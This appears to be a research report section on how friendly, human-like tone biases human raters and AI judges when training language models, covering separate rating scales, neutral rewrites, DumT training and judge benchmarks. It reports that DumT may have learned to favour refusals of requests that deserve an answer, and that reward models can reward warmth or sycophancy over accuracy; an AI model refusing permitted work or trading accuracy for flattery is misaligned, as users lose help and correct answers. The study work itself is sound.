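Expertise alone probably won't remove a stylistic preference. In MultiPref, experts preferred long, formatted and formal answers only slightly less than non-experts did. Experts are also scarce and cost more, so a developer could reserve them for requests where a hidden mistake would do the most harm.

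### Separate scales for accuracy and tone

Asking raters to score tone and accuracy separately lets the developer decide how much each should count, whereas a single question about which answer is better leaves that decision to each rater. Suppose a friendly answer scores 0.5 points higher than another for tone and 0.3 points lower for accuracy. The friendly answer wins by 0.2 points if the two scores count equally, but loses by 0.1 if accuracy counts double.

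Coyne's main recommendation is to give each quality its own raters, instructions and method of combining votes. For accuracy, a majority verdict is reasonable, because there is a correct answer and disagreement is mostly error. A majority verdict is also usually enough for tone if raters are judging on the designers' behalf. But if the ratings are meant to show what a community prefers, Coyne would keep the share of votes each answer received. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the warmer answer, a label of 0.55 records that slight preference, whereas majority voting records only that the warmer answer won.

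Coyne cites research in which ratings of individual qualities worked better than one overall rating. But separate scales do not guarantee independent judgements. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked each type of error separately and still missed most factual errors in assertive answers. If their overall impression influenced every score, more scales would only record that impression several times. Having different people rate accuracy and tone would keep a rater's tone score from influencing their accuracy score, but the accuracy raters would still see the tone.

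The method also requires more ratings and more computing, and somebody has to decide how much weight each quality gets. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal does not settle how, but he points out that a single overall rating also involves weighing the qualities, only less visibly.

### Rewriting both answers in a neutral style

Developers can hide the tone more directly by having a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before anyone rates them. The developers then apply the rater's choice to the original pair. If the rewriting removes every difference in style and changes nothing else, tone cannot affect the rater's choice.

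In practice, it is hard to change only the manner of an answer. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng et al.) catalogues 28 types of edit that people use to make a model's output less human-like. The catalogue started with nine types from earlier papers, and others were added from crowdworkers' rewrites. Thirteen of the types came only from the crowdworkers.

Some of these edits barely affect the content, such as removing greetings, exclamation marks, compliments and offers of further help. One participant changed "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." Other edits change what the answer tells the user. Participants removed unrequested advice and background information, added sources, and corrected mistakes, which they associated with people. A rewriting model that made such changes could remove the differences that raters are supposed to judge.

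Cheng and colleagues warn that some edits may fail to make an output less human-like or may increase the harm. For example, participants often removed words such as "maybe" because doubt seemed human, but sometimes added them so that an opinion would not sound like fact. Removing a justified "maybe" makes an answer sound more certain than it should, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters would be more likely to miss an error as a result. A neutral rewrite should therefore keep the answer's original level of confidence.

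The catalogue lists possible changes without showing whether they work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made the output seem less human-like. Neutral text can also be unpleasant to read. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng and colleagues instructed a model to sound less human-like, and people disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic".

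Even when raters see rewrites in a perfectly neutral tone, a reward model trained on the original answers can still learn to reward friendliness if the better answers tend to be friendlier. Training it on the neutral versions would prevent this, but the model would then have to score answers in a style missing from its training data. Raters who see only neutral versions also can't report that an answer to a grieving user was too cold, so a developer who cares about tone still needs a separate rating for it.

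### Ratings after longer use

Developers could ask people to rate a model after weeks of use, when the novelty of its friendly manner has worn off. The appeal of relationship-seeking models shrank over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial, so later ratings would probably overstate that appeal less than first impressions do.

The main drawback is that a late rating provides little information about any one answer. If a user reads 200 answers in a month and then gives the model 70 out of 100, that score does not show which answers to reinforce. Some participants will also drop out, and those who stay may be the ones who like the model most. Late ratings may also miss harm, since attachment to the relationship-seeking models remained even as their appeal declined.

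For practical requests, developers could instead ask users whether the advice worked after they have tried it. A warm tone doesn't affect whether advice fixes a router, so this should reduce the tone's influence on ratings. However, outcomes also depend on luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. A chatbot that recommended the winning ticket would get a high rating for bad advice. Averaging ratings over many users would reduce this problem. However, many requests, such as those for a poem or comfort, have no outcome to check.

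### Training on less human-like answers: DumT

Instead of changing how people rate, a developer can change which ratings the model learns from. DumT, the training method in *HUMT DUMT*, is the option here that most directly targets human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues took preference pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena and kept only those in which the preferred answer sounded less human than the rejected one:

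HumT(rejected) − HumT(preferred) > 0

They randomly chose 500 of these pairs and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a relatively small open model, on them. On 3,565 new prompts, DumT's answers had significantly lower HumT scores than those of the original model and the comparison model trained on 500 random pairs. When the researchers accepted only pairs with a larger difference in HumT, the method reduced human-like tone less and the models did worse on benchmarks.

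#### Benchmark results

Cheng and colleagues used RewardBench to check whether the training had damaged the models. RewardBench measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. DumT's overall score was slightly above the comparison model's, but the results on individual tests varied widely. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained on random pairs | DumT |
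|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval, easy | 91 | 22 | 12 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval, hard | 91 | 28 | 16 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 54 | 91 | 81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 72 | 88 | 96 |
| Answering requests that deserve an answer | 74 | 74 | 49 |

Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so DumT's 12 per cent means it consistently preferred the answers that RewardBench counts as worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the Chat section's focus on conversation, where the answers marked as better sound significantly more human. In one case, an answer that opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" is marked as better than one that goes straight to the point. This is probably because many of the better-marked answers came from polished chatbots that often opened this way. A model that has learned to avoid such openings will lose points even if its answers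 are just as useful.

Chat makes up a quarter of the overall score, so developers who choose models by RewardBench results may favour human-like tone without meaning to. But the focus on tone cannot explain most of DumT's fall on these tests, because the model trained on random pairs also fell, to 22 and 28 per cent. The rest must come from another effect of the training, or from the slight preference for less human-like answers already present in the random pairs.

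Tone doesn't fully explain DumT's gains either. DumT did much better than the original model on some adversarial tests in another section, even though openings such as "Certainly!" appear in 25 per cent of the correct answers there and only 11 per cent of the incorrect ones. A clear drawback of selecting pairs by HumT is the drop from 74 to 49 per cent on requests that deserve an answer, which the comparison model did not show. DumT may have come to favour refusals too much.

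#### What people preferred

To find out whether people liked the result, Cheng and colleagues picked 500 prompts on which DumT sounded clearly less human than the original model. Three people compared the two answers to each prompt. The majority preferred DumT on 40 per cent of the prompts and the original on 36 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 points in favour of the original model to 12 points in favour of DumT, so the result is consistent with a modest preference for either. The gap was largest on prompts from PRISM (44 to 35 per cent) and almost disappeared on those from UltraFeedback (38 to 37 per cent).

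People who preferred DumT often found its answers "less wordy" or "more to the point", so they may have been rewarding brevity as well as a less human manner. One parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by expressing sympathy, while DumT went almost directly to advice. The rater preferred DumT, but other grieving parents might not.

DumT trains a model only on pairs where raters preferred the less human-like answer. This does not correct biased ratings, and it means the researchers have in effect decided which way the model should change. That is legitimate if raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, but the result is then not evidence of what the public wants. The two answers in a selected pair may also differ in length or in the quality of the models that wrote them, and the trained model will learn from those differences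 too.

Other methods act at the same stage. Arena's statistical control for sentiment removes some of the effect of tone from a ranking. The retraining that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried can reduce a reward model's bias toward jargon or vagueness, though it overcorrected for sycophancy.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and a language model uses them to choose between answers. One principle could be to prefer the more accurate answer, however friendly the other one is. AI judges aren't affected by fatigue or loneliness, and they apply the same principles every time.

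Coyne points out that human judgement remains part of this process. The principles reflect the designers' preferences, and the AI judge interprets words such as "harmful" based on the human writing it was trained on. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles. This could give the public a say in how warm a model should be, but the judge would still have to apply the principles without being affected by tone itself.

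Emotional tone influences AI judges. The benchmark paper *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this with cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions of answers, and the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) says AI judges tend to favour cheerful or neutral answers over negative or fearful ones. If that is right, AI judges that replaced human raters would still tend to prefer a cheerful answer to a gloomy one.

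Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the benchmark's tests with newer judges. Seven were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted choice and don't write any text. To avoid counting random changes of mind as bias, the researchers calculated:

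excess = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the judge sees the same prompt again

If 12 per cent of verdicts change after a rewrite and 2 per cent change on repetition, the excess is 10 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues count a cue as a bias only if the excess is reliably above 5 points. By this standard, emotional tone biased all eight typed decision models and affected them more than any other cue. The ordinary judges of 2026 reacted to tone at least as strongly as those of 2024, although they had almost stopped favouring answers because of their position.

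Giving the better answer an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99 to 42 per cent, which means these judges strongly penalized emotion. Three of the four tones included in this figure were negative, so it does not show how the judges would treat an ordinary chatbot's mild cheerfulness.

"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning in this test. Both answers to each question were meant to be correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite may make an answer less clear, so a judge that stops preferring it may be right. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only rewrites that are as clear as the originals could isolate the effect of tone.

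Tone still biased all eight typed decision models when the researchers asked them about each criterion, such as helpfulness and accuracy, separately. This is another reason to doubt that separate scales are enough on their own. A developer might also accept an AI judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to people. That works for most of the cues in the study, but an emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

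These tests concern emotion, and there is less evidence about human-like phrasing. The AI labels in UltraFeedback slightly favoured less human-like answers, and in MultiPref GPT-4 Turbo favoured formal language somewhat more than people did. Replacing raters with AI judges might therefore make models sound a little less human, but because of the judges' own bias rather than fairer assessment.

Developers can at least check AI judges cheaply. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgements cost between 2 and 20 US cents with typed decision models and between 31 cents and $7.28 with the ordinary judges of 2026. Showing a judge the answers in both orders and averaging its two probabilities removes its bias towards a position. A developer could try something similar with tone by rewriting the warm answer plainly and the plain answer warmly, then asking the judge again. If the verdict changes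 with the tone, the pair should go to a person who can check the facts.
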